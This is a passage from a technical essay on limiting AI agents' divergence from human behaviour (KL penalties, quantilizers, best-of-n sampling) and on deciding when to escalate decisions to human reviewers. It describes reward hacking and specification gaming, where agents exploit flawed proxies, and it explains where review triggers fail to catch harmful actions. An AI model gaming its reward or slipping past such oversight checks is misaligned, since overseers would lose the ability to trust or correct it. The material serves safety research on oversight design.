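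Real reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models. The larger, Starling 7B, gave scores that looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, on 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards could be heavy-tailed, since heavy tails are common elsewhere, such as in financial returns.

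Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also report that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore made the tails heavy by raising the magnitude of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. They used a stronger reward model to stand in for the true reward. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point.

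They then replaced KL with the Rényi divergence, which in the notation used here is

D_λ = [1/(λ − 1)] × ln Σ π(a) exp((λ − 1) × gap(a))

As λ approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Higher values of λ give more weight to the largest gaps, and in the limit only the largest gap counts. With λ between 2 and 10, the stand-in for true reward typically rose and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a model to find nonsense token sequences that a reward model scores highly. The heavy tails in that case came from weaknesses in the reward model. The models were small and no humans judged the output, but the pattern fits the example above, in which the average hides large individual gaps.

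Some alternatives to KL are no better. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent optimizing a proxy under a cap on this distance raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy, even when the base policy perfectly copies a trusted human.

### How much divergence is too much?

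Light tails don't settle the matter. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and the utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true utility as high as one likes. Yet researchers had already watched true reward fall under optimization. The classic measurements are from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model played the part of the human judges and supplied the labels for training smaller proxies, and language models were then optimized against the proxies. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and k and c for constants fitted to each method, the large model's score followed these curves:

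Best-of-n sampling: R = d(k − c × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(k − c × ln d)

Both rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that error and utility are not independent, since the responses that a proxy overrates most may also be bad.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This can't make any response more than n times as likely, so the gap is at most ln n. If an agent picks the highest-scoring of 20 human-like drafts, the gap therefore stays below 3 nats, however bad that draft is.

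Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare optimization methods. They also note that a very small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while using little KL, as happened with the silent teacher two years later. In their experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The true score depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty.

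*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Models with a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as reply length. This is at least consistent with Cohen and colleagues' claim that tight budgets favour simple behaviour.

The most recent work asks how large a KL budget the data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a proxy trained on M comparisons between pairs of responses and a policy with a KL budget of K nats. They prove, for normally distributed true rewards, that

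true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the true reward and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), extra divergence risks over-optimizing the proxy. The useful budget thus grows with the logarithm of the data, and going from 10 to 20 nats takes about 22,000 times as many comparisons.

They tested the effect of the amount of data using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. For their smallest proxy, the predicted √(ln M) curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best true score and plain ln M explained 99.0 percent. That test hardly separates the two, although the predicted curve fit better for larger proxies. Under either curve, more data about what people prefer raises the safe limit only gradually, and in Cohen and colleagues' theorem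 more data about what people do barely raises it at all.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the imitation policy with the pessimistic policy introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The pessimistic policy chooses an action as follows.

1. Rank the candidate models of the human by their current weight.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
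3. For each action, take the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These lowest values usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, ask the human to choose, and learn from the answer.

Suppose one model of the buyers has a weight of 0.99 and gives a probability of 0.60 to renewing, 0.30 to negotiating, 0.10 to switching and 0 to splitting an order. A second model has a weight of 0.01 and gives the same actions probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the two by weight, so it splits an order with probability 0.001. With α at 0.001, the pessimistic imitator keeps both models and gives the four actions probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.10 and 0. It asks for help the remaining 10 percent of the time. An agent with any nonzero probability of splitting an order has an infinite gap from the pessimistic imitator.

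The guarantee depends on the true model of the human staying in the kept set. If that model starts with weight w, it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the pessimistic probability of any action is never above the human's. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a KL limit measured against the pessimistic imitator is at least as strict as one measured against the human. They describe the change as going from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The same inequality holds for single actions, so the measured gap can be larger than the agent's true difference from the human, but not smaller.

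An agent under such a limit must be free to refuse to act, because every available action may have a pessimistic probability of zero. Ideally it then hands the decision to a person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a bound on how often the imitator itself asks for help:

expected sum over all time of (probability of asking)³ ≤ N × (24/w + 12) / α³

where N is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite, so requests must become rare in the end. But the bound is enormous. With four actions, w at 0.01 and α at 0.0001, it comes to about 10^16, enough to permit a 10 percent chance of asking at each of the next 10^19 decisions.

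The imitator did far better than that in a simulation by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. They simulated a travel agency whose clients leave if their restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million candidate models of the employee who makes the recommendations. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left.

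Using this in a real company faces serious obstacles. The true model of the human has to be among the candidates, which is unlikely for a real person, and someone has to choose α without knowing w. The guarantee also covers only what the humans would not do, so it doesn't protect against harmful things they really do. When Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had found a practical way to compute such an imitator at the scale of a language model. They suggest that a group of separately trained imitation models might approximate the kept set, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant account of what the human might do.

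## Can limiting the gap replace human review?

Under the trigger, an agent can propose anything, and a person reviews the decision when the gap is large. A designer could instead limit the agent's gap so that it never gets large, which might make the reviewer unnecessary. The best-known design of this kind is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which samples from the best-scoring fraction q of the actions the imitation policy would take.

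### The quantilizer and its bound

A quantilizer chooses an action as follows.

1. Rank the available actions by proxy reward.
2. Starting from the top, collect actions until their imitation probabilities add up to q. If the last one overshoots, count only the part of its probability that is needed.
3. Pick one of the collected actions at random, in proportion to the probability counted.

With q = 1 this is plain imitation. As q approaches zero, the agent always takes the highest-scoring action that people ever take. Since the collected probabilities add up to q, step 3 amounts to dividing each of them by q, so

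π(a) ≤ h(a) / q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives Taylor's bound:

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ h(a) c(a)

The agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times the imitation policy's, or ten times when q = 0.1. This bound holds even if nobody knows the cost function or has written it down.

The cap means that no action's gap exceeds ln(1/q). A policy that broke the cap for even one action would lose the guarantee, because a cost function could assign cost to that action alone. Among the policies that respect the cap, the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward, because it gives the best-scoring action as much probability as the cap permits, then the next best, and so on. MIRI calls quantilization optimal in this sense.

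In the purchasing example, switching supplier (C) and splitting the order (D) have imitation probabilities that add up to exactly 0.1, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses between those two.

| Action | Imitation policy | KL-regularized agent (β = 1) | Quantilizer (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: renew | 0.60 | 0.185 | 0 |
| B: negotiate | 0.30 | 0.251 | 0 |
| C: switch supplier | 0.099 | 0.226 | 0.99 |
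| D: split the order | 0.001 | 0.338 | 0.01 |
| Expected cost if D costs 1,000 | 1 | 338 | 10 |

The quantilizer does far less damage than the KL-regularized agent, but it isn't always better than imitation. Suppose the cost is in the same units as the proxy reward. The quantilizer's average proxy reward is 3.05, or −6.95 after subtracting the cost. The imitation policy's is 1.51, or 0.51 after subtracting the cost. With these numbers, the quantilizer beats imitation only if a split order costs less than about 172.

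### The gap stops telling actions apart

Under this quantilizer, C and D have the same gap, ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A trigger at 3 nats never fires, and a trigger at 2 nats sends every order to the reviewer. No threshold flags the split orders without also flagging the changes of supplier.

The exception is the action at the cut-off, which gets less than its full share. At q = 0.01 the quantilizer splits 10 percent of orders and changes supplier in the rest. D then has a gap of 4.61 nats and C only 2.21, so the 3-nat trigger would work. But it would work only because there are a few large options. With thousands of finely divided actions, nearly everything the agent did would have the same gap.

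Surprise still distinguishes C (2.31 nats) from D (6.91 nats) because it depends only on the imitation policy. For agents that write text, however, any exact wording is improbable, as described earlier. A company could then keep an uncapped policy only to measure the gap. For example, the gaps for C and D differ by 5 nats when calculated from the KL-regularized agent's probabilities.

### Cars, robots and pinball

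*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three tasks where behaviour the designer doesn't want can score well on the proxy.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Human runs | What the pure optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
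| One-legged robot | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

To approximate a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human runs by proxy reward and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction q, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the pure optimizers in all three tasks. In the robot task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also substantially outperformed plain imitation, but larger values of q brought little improvement. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

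This is nearly the reverse of what the theory suggests, since pinball was the only task where the bound applied. The data may be part of the reason, since the top 1 percent is 38 runs for the robot but only about 4 for pinball. In pinball, the proxy reward didn't rise consistently as q fell, so the networks had apparently not learned whatever made the best players score well. A network trained on a few good runs also only approximates a quantilizer, so its gap isn't guaranteed to stay below ln(1/q).

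### Where the bound gives little protection

The bound covers harms that the proxy leaves out, but not benefits. Carey splits the true reward into the proxy and an implicit part that the designer left out. If the implicit part can be any size, positive or negative, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Suppose renewing contracts builds goodwill that the proxy leaves out. In the human records, this benefit offsets the harm from split orders, so human buying looks safe on average. The quantilizer in the table splits ten times as many orders and never renews contracts, so it increases the harm and loses the goodwill that offset it.

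Catastrophes are another difficulty. A company can absorb ten times its usual losses from split orders, but a tenfold increase is more serious when one mistake would end the company. If people cause such a disaster once in a million decisions, the agent may cause it once in 100,000. The cap makes the disaster rarer than it might be under a pure optimizer, but doesn't stop the agent when it is about to cause one.

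Repeated decisions can also multiply the bound. If harms add up, a hundred decisions at q = 0.1 cause at most ten times the expected harm of a hundred decisions by the imitation policy. But if serious harm requires three split orders in a row, the imitation policy causes it with probability 10^−9 and the quantilizer with probability 10^−6, a thousand times as often. In general, a harm that needs n particular decisions can become (1/q)^n times as likely. According to MIRI, Taylor had already found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

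The designer can restore the original bound by quantilizing whole plans instead of single decisions. The gaps in a plan must then add up to at most ln(1/q). Over a hundred contracts at q = 0.1, this allows an average of at most 0.023 nats per contract, which leaves the agent little room to do better than the people it imitates.

The bound also compares the agent with the imitation policy rather than with people. If the company's real buyers never split orders and the 0.001 is the imitation policy's mistake, the quantilizer makes that mistake ten times as often.

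*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building a quantilizer from a language model, describes a worse version of this problem. One could prompt the model to write as a good and capable person and keep the best of many samples. But stricter selection relies more on unlikely samples, some of which may imitate something other than a good person, such as a deceptive AI posing as one. The essay concludes that a quantilizer becomes more powerful than the underlying model only by becoming more dangerous. A commenter replied that a quantilizer should be compared with an ordinary optimizer instead, and that an unsafe training distribution matters more than the selection.

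### Best-of-n sampling

The essay uses best-of-n sampling, which makes no action more than n times as likely, so Taylor's bound holds with n in place of 1/q. With n = 10, the purchasing agent splits 0.996 percent of orders, almost the same as the quantilizer's rate. It changes supplier in 64 percent of cases, negotiates in 34 percent and renews in under 1 percent. The gap is 2.30 nats for splitting an order (D) and 1.87 for changing supplier (C), so a trigger could only just distinguish the two.

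The benefit of drawing more samples grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that when true rewards follow a normal distribution, even a perfect judge gains at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations by picking from n samples. Going from 10 samples to 1,000 raises the expected best reward from about 1.5 to 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the bound on expected harm rises a hundredfold.

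With an imperfect judge, more samples can make the results worse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, let ε be the judge's typical (root-mean-square) error on the base policy's own responses. The cap allows the average error on the responses that best-of-n selects to grow to √n × ε, which is about 90ε at n = 8,192. The paper also constructs cases where the loss grows at about that rate.

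One test of this used school mathematics problems and a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, with 8,192 samples per question. Best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the base model when the weakest of four reward models scored the answers, and raised it by 13.1 percent when the largest did.

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which makes an action's probability ratio grow in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. With β = 1, the purchasing agent would split 0.75 percent of orders instead of 34 percent. In the mathematics test, this method gained 0.9 percent with the weakest judge and 12.4 percent with the largest, so it mainly helped where the proxy was poor.

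Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as n, the number of sampled responses, grows, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Their method for finding the best n needs a sample of responses with known true rewards. They also study a softer selection rule, which usually picks a high-scoring sample but not always the top one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a tighter bound on the loss for this softer rule when the proxy is over-optimized.

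### Setting the cap from data

A quantilizer's designer has to choose q, but Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, set a similar cap using records of a policy already known to be safe enough. They cap the optimized policy's probability of each action at a multiple of the safe policy's, then rescale. To choose the multiple, they raise it step by step, reweighting the recorded outcomes to estimate how often the capped policy would cause harm. They add an allowance for the next, unseen case and stop before the estimate exceeds the rate the user tolerates.

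This is demanding when harms are rare. Suppose a company tolerates harm in 1 percent of decisions and has 1,000 harmless records. The allowance for the unseen case by itself limits the final probability ratio to roughly 10. If one of those records were instead a harmful split order, the limit would fall to about 5.

In one test, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that resembles designing biological molecules. Without a cap, more than 80 percent of its proposals soon broke the constraints. The cap kept violations near the chosen rate, and moderate caps slightly improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials. Prinster and colleagues point out that their guarantee holds on average and is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a given situation, which is what a reviewer has to decide.

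*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives another reason to cap the ratio. When people's judgements are used to correct a proxy, the remaining loss depends on how well the judged cases cover what the trained policy will do. A sample of ordinary human decisions covers a capped agent fairly well. But the KL-regularized purchasing agent splits orders 338 times as often as the imitation policy, so such a sample would contain very few of the split orders that people need to judge.

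### Limit, escalate or both

Prinster and colleagues' kind of cap works better with a review trigger than the quantilizer's does. Capping the KL-regularized purchasing agent's probabilities at ten times the imitation policy's and then rescaling them leaves the agent splitting 1.5 percent of orders. The gap is 2.70 nats for D (splitting the order) and 1.22 for C, so a 2-nat trigger catches only the split orders. The quantilizer earns more proxy reward under its cap, but it does so by raising C to the same ratio as D, so no threshold on the gap can separate the two.

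The table compares the designs, again with a cost of 1,000 for each split order that goes through.

| Design | Decisions reviewed per 1,000 | Expected cost if reviewers stop every split | Expected cost if they miss one split in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit: quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Escalate: KL-regularized agent, 3-nat gap trigger | 338 | 0 | 34 |
| Both: quantilizer, 3-nat surprise trigger | 10 | 0 | 1 |
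| Both: capped KL-regularized agent, 2-nat gap trigger | 15 | 0 | 1.5 |

A limit alone needs no reviewers, but every split order the agent chooses goes through. With escalation alone, reviewers would see a third of all decisions and would have to stop 97 percent of the splits just to match the quantilizer without review. With both, reviewers would see 10 or 15 cases in a thousand.

The combination looks less attractive if D is the harmless rebate from the earlier example, with a true value of 8. The KL-regularized agent would claim the rebate in about a third of cases, with a reviewer approving each claim, while the quantilizer would claim it in only one case in a hundred. A cap therefore suits jobs where rare, high-scoring actions are mostly mistakes. If many of them are real improvements, escalation alone keeps more of the benefit, provided the company can pay for the reviewers' time.

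## When is it worth asking a person to decide?

A review is worth paying for when it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. For a single decision, let p be the probability that the agent's action is an error, C the cost of that error and c the cost of a review. If the reviewer catches every error, escalating costs c, while letting the action through costs pC on average. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

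p > c / C

In the purchasing example a split order costs 1,000. If a review costs 5, the threshold is 0.5 percent, so a person should see any order with more than one chance in 200 of being a mistake. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule from the other side: the agent should act alone only if it is at least 99.5 percent likely to be right. They also prove that a constant bias in the estimate of that probability raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. If the estimates are one percentage point too optimistic, the agent acts alone until its true chance of being right falls to 98.5 percent. Near that limit, each skipped review saves 5 and loses 15. (They find that language models' own thresholds for asking vary widely.)

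The gap measures none of these three quantities. Suppose that 2 percent of contract renewals contain a hidden overcharge of 1,000. The expected loss on a renewal is then 20, four times the price of a review, so a reviewer who could spot the overcharge should check every renewal, but the 3-nat trigger would escalate none of them.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

Suppose the reviewer decides the case afresh and gets it wrong with probability e. Escalation then leaves an expected loss of eC on top of the fee, and it pays only when

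p > e + c / C

With e at 2 percent, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 2.5 percent. If the reviewer is wrong as often as the agent, even a free review isn't worth having. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) combines both costs in one formula, α × [1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0] + β. In the example, α is 1,000 and β is 5.

Under the trigger, though, the reviewer sees a proposed action and approves or rejects it. Let m be the probability of approving a bad action, f the probability of rejecting a good one, and F the cost of that rejection. The rule becomes

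p > (c + fF) / ((1 − m)C + fF)

With m at 10 percent, f at 5 percent and F at 100, the threshold rises to 1.1 percent. Most of the increase comes from good orders that the reviewer wrongly blocks. If f were zero, the threshold would be 0.56 percent. A reviewer who can't judge the decision at all has an m close to 1, so their review prevents almost nothing.

An agent's uncertainty is therefore not enough to justify a review. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. The goal is to ask for help as rarely as possible while capping how often the agent goes without help that would have improved its output. Under the best rule, the agent asks when the probability that help would improve its output is above a threshold, so it keeps the hard cases that nobody can improve.

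### Learning where the human is better

Learning to defer estimates from data who is likelier to be right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, propose it for a model that can either answer or pass the case to a human. Under the older approach, rejection learning, the model pays a fixed penalty for each pass, so it passes whenever it is unsure enough. Madras and colleagues replace the penalty with the human's own loss on the case:

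total loss = sum over cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × human's loss]

Here s is 1 if the model passes the decision to the human and 0 if it answers. Rejection learning is the special case in which the human's loss is constant. The difference matters when a model that detects melanoma is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind, but the doctor is even worse at it. The model should then answer even though its confidence is low.

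Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show how to train one network both to answer and to decide when to defer to an expert. Each training example needs an input, the correct answer and the expert's answer. The loss they want to minimize counts an error when the network answers wrongly or defers to an expert who is wrong, and it can include a penalty for asking. They prove that without this penalty, the best policy defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

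Counting errors directly is hard to optimize, so they give the network an extra output for "defer" and train it on a substitute:

loss = −ln(probability of the correct answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × ln(probability of deferring)

A training example raises the probability of deferring only if the expert got it right. If the expert was wrong, the second term of the loss is zero, however much the expert and the model disagreed. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, if the network can represent any function, minimizing this loss leads to the same decisions as minimizing the number of errors.

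A hypothetical case shows how much this can differ from a rule based on disagreement. A company makes two kinds of yes-or-no decision, and the agent and the reviewer make mistakes independently.

| Decision | Agent right | Reviewer right | They differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder a spare part? | 95% | 80% | 23% |
| Accept a service contract? | 85% | 97% | 17% |

A rule that defers where the two differ most would send the spare parts to the reviewer and raise the error rate on them from 5 to 20 percent. Learning to defer would send the reviewer the service contracts instead and cut the error rate on those from 15 to 3 percent.

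The gap has the advantage of needing only records of what people did, which the company already has. Learning to defer also needs the correct answer to each case, and purchasing records rarely show whether a different order would have been better. The expert answers it trains on should also resemble those of the people who will do the reviewing. Madras and colleagues think that answers pooled from many decision-makers could be used for this. But a reviewer with more time and information than the original buyers may be right more often, and old records can't show how much more often.

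### The gap as one input

A fixed threshold of 3 nats treats a box of pens and a five-year contract alike. To take the stakes into account, the company could convert the gap into a probability of error and then apply the cost rule. Logistic regression on reviewed cases is a simple way to do it:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × gap

Suppose the fit gives a = −7 and b = 0.8. With a perfect reviewer who costs 5, the thresholds are as follows.

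| Cost of an error | Escalate if p exceeds | Escalate if the gap exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5.1 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 2.1 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | −0.8 nats |

On the most expensive orders, the reviewer would see even some actions that people are twice as likely as the agent to take. The regression can also include the size of the order, the supplier's history or anything else that predicts errors. If b is near zero, the gap doesn't help predict errors and the company can drop it. The company needs to reset a and b, like the threshold in nats, whenever the KL penalty changes.

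Kiyani and colleagues tested a similar design, called an anchored score, which converts an existing signal to log-odds and adds a correction learned from features of the case. Their signal was the language model's own confidence, and the help came from withheld information, a database engine or a stronger model. Using three models on four tasks, they compared the anchored score, and a score built from the features alone, with letting the model decide when to ask for help. At the same rate of missed opportunities, the anchored score led to fewer requests for help in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the features-only score did so in all 12. A good anchor sped up learning, but a misleading one slowed it down because the correction first had to undo it. They didn't try the gap as an anchor, although they expect other signals to behave the same way.

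### Disagreement in peer review

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested disagreement as a way to ration human effort. They used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. Three language models scored the papers on ten aspects, such as clarity, novelty and whether the evidence supports the claims, though one model covered only 1,995 papers. A selection rule then picked a few aspects for human judgement, and a regression predicted each paper's average reviewer score from the AI scores and those judgements.

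The disagreement rule used only the AI's output to predict how far the AI and human scores would differ on each aspect, then picked the aspects with the largest predicted differences. The table gives the average error, in points of reviewer score, when a rule could pick two aspects. The ranges cover three language models and two kinds of regression.

| Human input | Average error |
|---|---|
| None, AI scores only | 0.698–0.823 |
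| Two aspects at random | 0.580–0.676 |
| Two with the largest predicted disagreement | 0.564–0.615 |
| Two by relevance × residual uncertainty | 0.476–0.517 |
| The same two for every paper (evidence, novelty) | 0.476–0.516 |
| All ten aspects, without AI scores | 0.466–0.497 |

Disagreement beat random choice in five of the six set-ups, mostly by a small margin, and lost to it in the sixth. The rule that did much better scores each aspect by

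relevance² × variance of the human judgement that the AI scores leave unexplained

Relevance here means how strongly the unexplained part predicts the final score. Tan and colleagues point out that settling a large disagreement gains nothing if it concerns something with no bearing on the outcome. A large difference can also be perfectly predictable. If the AI scores every paper two points too high but ranks the papers as people do, a regression can subtract the two points, so nobody needs to be asked. Similarly, if a purchasing agent always rounds orders up to a full pallet, its gap could be large on every order, but the reviewer would learn nothing new after the first few.

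This method resembles the proposed trigger, but it picks parts of a case instead of whole decisions and compares scores instead of probabilities. In the study, a language model extracted the human judgements from old reviews and no reviewer answered questions, so the errors are probably lower than they would be in live use. Still, the gap probably has the same weakness, because it also has no term for relevance.

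A fixed choice of aspects did as well as the best rule, so a company might do as well by always reviewing certain kinds of purchase. Rules fitted to past records also give too little weight to subjects those records rarely mention. Only 1.6 to 3.8 percent of the reviews discussed ethics, and the best rule never selected it. Tan and colleagues recommend always sending such subjects to a person and fully reviewing a random sample of cases.

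### When reviewers are busy

The price of a review also depends on who is waiting for one. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a language model that can send questions to a limited pool of experts, where the questions queue. They prove that the best policy defers when

error cost × probability of error > review fee + extra future cost of a longer queue

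As the queue grows, the right-hand side grows too, and the system should keep more of the doubtful cases.

Suppose the purchasing reviewer handles one order an hour, ten orders are already waiting, and each hour's delay to an order costs 2. A new order sent for review waits ten hours, which costs 20. If 15 more orders arrive before the queue clears, each waits an extra hour, which costs another 30. These delays raise the cost of the review from 5 to 55. For an error cost of 1,000, the review threshold rises from a 0.5 to a 5.5 percent chance of error, or from 2.1 to 5.2 nats of divergence under the regression above. An order on which a mistake would cost 100,000 should still go to the reviewer if the chance of a mistake is at least 0.055 percent.

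In this model, the system has to accept the language model's answer when the queue is full. An agent about to do something irreversible needs another option, such as waiting or taking a safe default action.

Reviews are also the only source of evidence about how often the agent is wrong. If the agent happens to be right in the first few reviews of one kind of order, the system may stop sending that kind for review and never discover that the agent often gets it wrong. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore assumes a pessimistic accuracy for each confidence level and relaxes the assumption as reviews come in. They tested it on mathematics and medical questions, using the recorded answers in place of experts who are never wrong. They measured confidence by how often the model's repeated answers agreed. On the medical questions, this measure was nearly uninformative, and a system that took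 it at face value had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning version. Taking it at face value worked about as well as the main algorithm on the mathematics questions, where the measure was informative.

The gap needs the same check before anyone relies on it. If reviewers see only high-gap decisions, the company has no data on errors at low gaps, and the regression has to extrapolate. Kiyani and colleagues deal with this by asking for help on a small random share of cases below the threshold.

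### Asking before it is too late

In a longer task, later events affect how much harm an error does and whether a reviewer can still correct it. Suppose the purchasing agent lets the deadline for leaving a contract pass in March. In June the supplier doubles its price, and the agent proposes to pay. Any buyer would now pay, so the gap is small, and a reviewer could only approve. It would have been better to ask the reviewer in March, before the deadline passed.

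*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) compares deferring to an expert now with deferring one step later. Its system learns a model of how patients respond to treatment and uses it to simulate both choices, allowing for later deferrals. The system defers now if the probability is high enough that this would improve on waiting by more than the penalty for asking.

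One test used an artificial task with eight states, one of which carries a penalty. The agent makes its mistakes in three earlier states, where the immediate reward is still good but a wrong action makes the penalty likelier. The sequential method deferred in those three states. A version that used only the immediate reward deferred only after the agent had reached the penalty state.

The table gives the value achieved in each test (higher is better), with the share of steps deferred in brackets.

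| Task | Agent alone | Expert alone | Method of Madras and colleagues | Method of Mozannar and Sontag | Sequential method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task | −1.80 | 5.49 | 5.73 (100%) | 6.37 (47%) | 8.03 (51%) |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.20 | 34.24 | 35.39 (33%) | −15.16 (1%) | 36.93 (40%) |
| HIV records, first case | 5.84 | 14.12 | 3.33 (40%) | 3.82 (29%) | 14.79 (34%) |
| HIV records, second case | 3.29 | 5.63 | 4.97 (36%) | 4.73 (42%) | 8.75 (46%) |

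In the first HIV case, both one-step methods did worse than never deferring. Insulin takes effect quickly, so the diabetes results were closer, except for one method that rarely deferred. The experts in these tests were treatment policies, not clinicians making live decisions. The sequential method also needs enough data to model what each action leads to.

Some errors cannot be repaired. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent must either ask its mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes, the agent can ask less and less often while its extra risk goes to zero.

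Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that also have to earn reward. In their example, "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent on its own can't tell which is which without trying one. They also criticise a common way of scoring such agents, which compares the agent with a better policy only in the situations the agent reaches. An agent in Hell then gets a perfect score, since every action there is equally good. A per-decision gap has the same defect, as with the payment in June.

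The agent asks its mentor when its situation is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what the mentor did in similar ones. Over many decisions, both its average shortfall from the mentor's performance and its rate of asking approach zero. But the guaranteed bound on the shortfall shrinks very slowly when situations vary in many ways. If describing a situation takes ten numbers, halving the bound takes about four million times as many decisions. The agent also needs a measure of similarity that reliably predicts when the mentor's earlier choices still apply.

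## How does the gap differ from an alarm for unfamiliar situations?

Plaut and colleagues' rule for asking the mentor is a novelty alarm. Novelty is how unlike the training data the current situation is. It depends on the situation alone, so a system can compute it before the agent has proposed anything, whereas the gap needs a proposed action. If p(s) is the probability of a situation in the human records, then

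−ln p(s, a) = −ln p(s) − ln h(a | s)

The left side measures how rare it is for a person to be in this situation and take this action. On the right, the first term is novelty and the second is surprise, which the gap cannot exceed. Either term can be large while the other is close to zero.

### Four combinations

Suppose a cleaning contract runs out, the price hasn't changed, and the purchasing agent renews it. Neither alarm fires, because both the situation and the action are familiar. If the agent instead splits the same order into five, the gap can trigger a review, but a novelty alarm won't, because the company has handled thousands of such contracts.

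Now suppose a port closes, the supplier can't deliver, and the agent pays an unknown broker in full before anything ships. Both alarms should fire, because no buyer in the records has faced a closed port and buyers almost never pay strangers in advance.

The most worrying combination is an unfamiliar situation in which the two policies agree. Suppose the government puts a supplier on a sanctions list, which has never happened to this company. The notice is in the agent's input, but nothing in the training data shows how to respond to it. Everything else looks like a routine renewal, so both policies extrapolate from routine renewals and favour renewing. A real buyer would probably have called the legal department, so the imitation policy predicts human behaviour wrongly. Because the two policies agree, the gap is near zero, and only a novelty alarm can catch the mistake.

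Agents trained with a KL penalty are especially prone to this because their gaps track advantage, as shown earlier. If training taught the agent nothing about sanctions, it may expect the same reward from every action. Every gap is then zero and the agent copies the imitation policy exactly, so their agreement is no evidence that renewing is right.

Novelty isn't the same as harm either. The first order for a new warehouse is unfamiliar and almost certainly fine.

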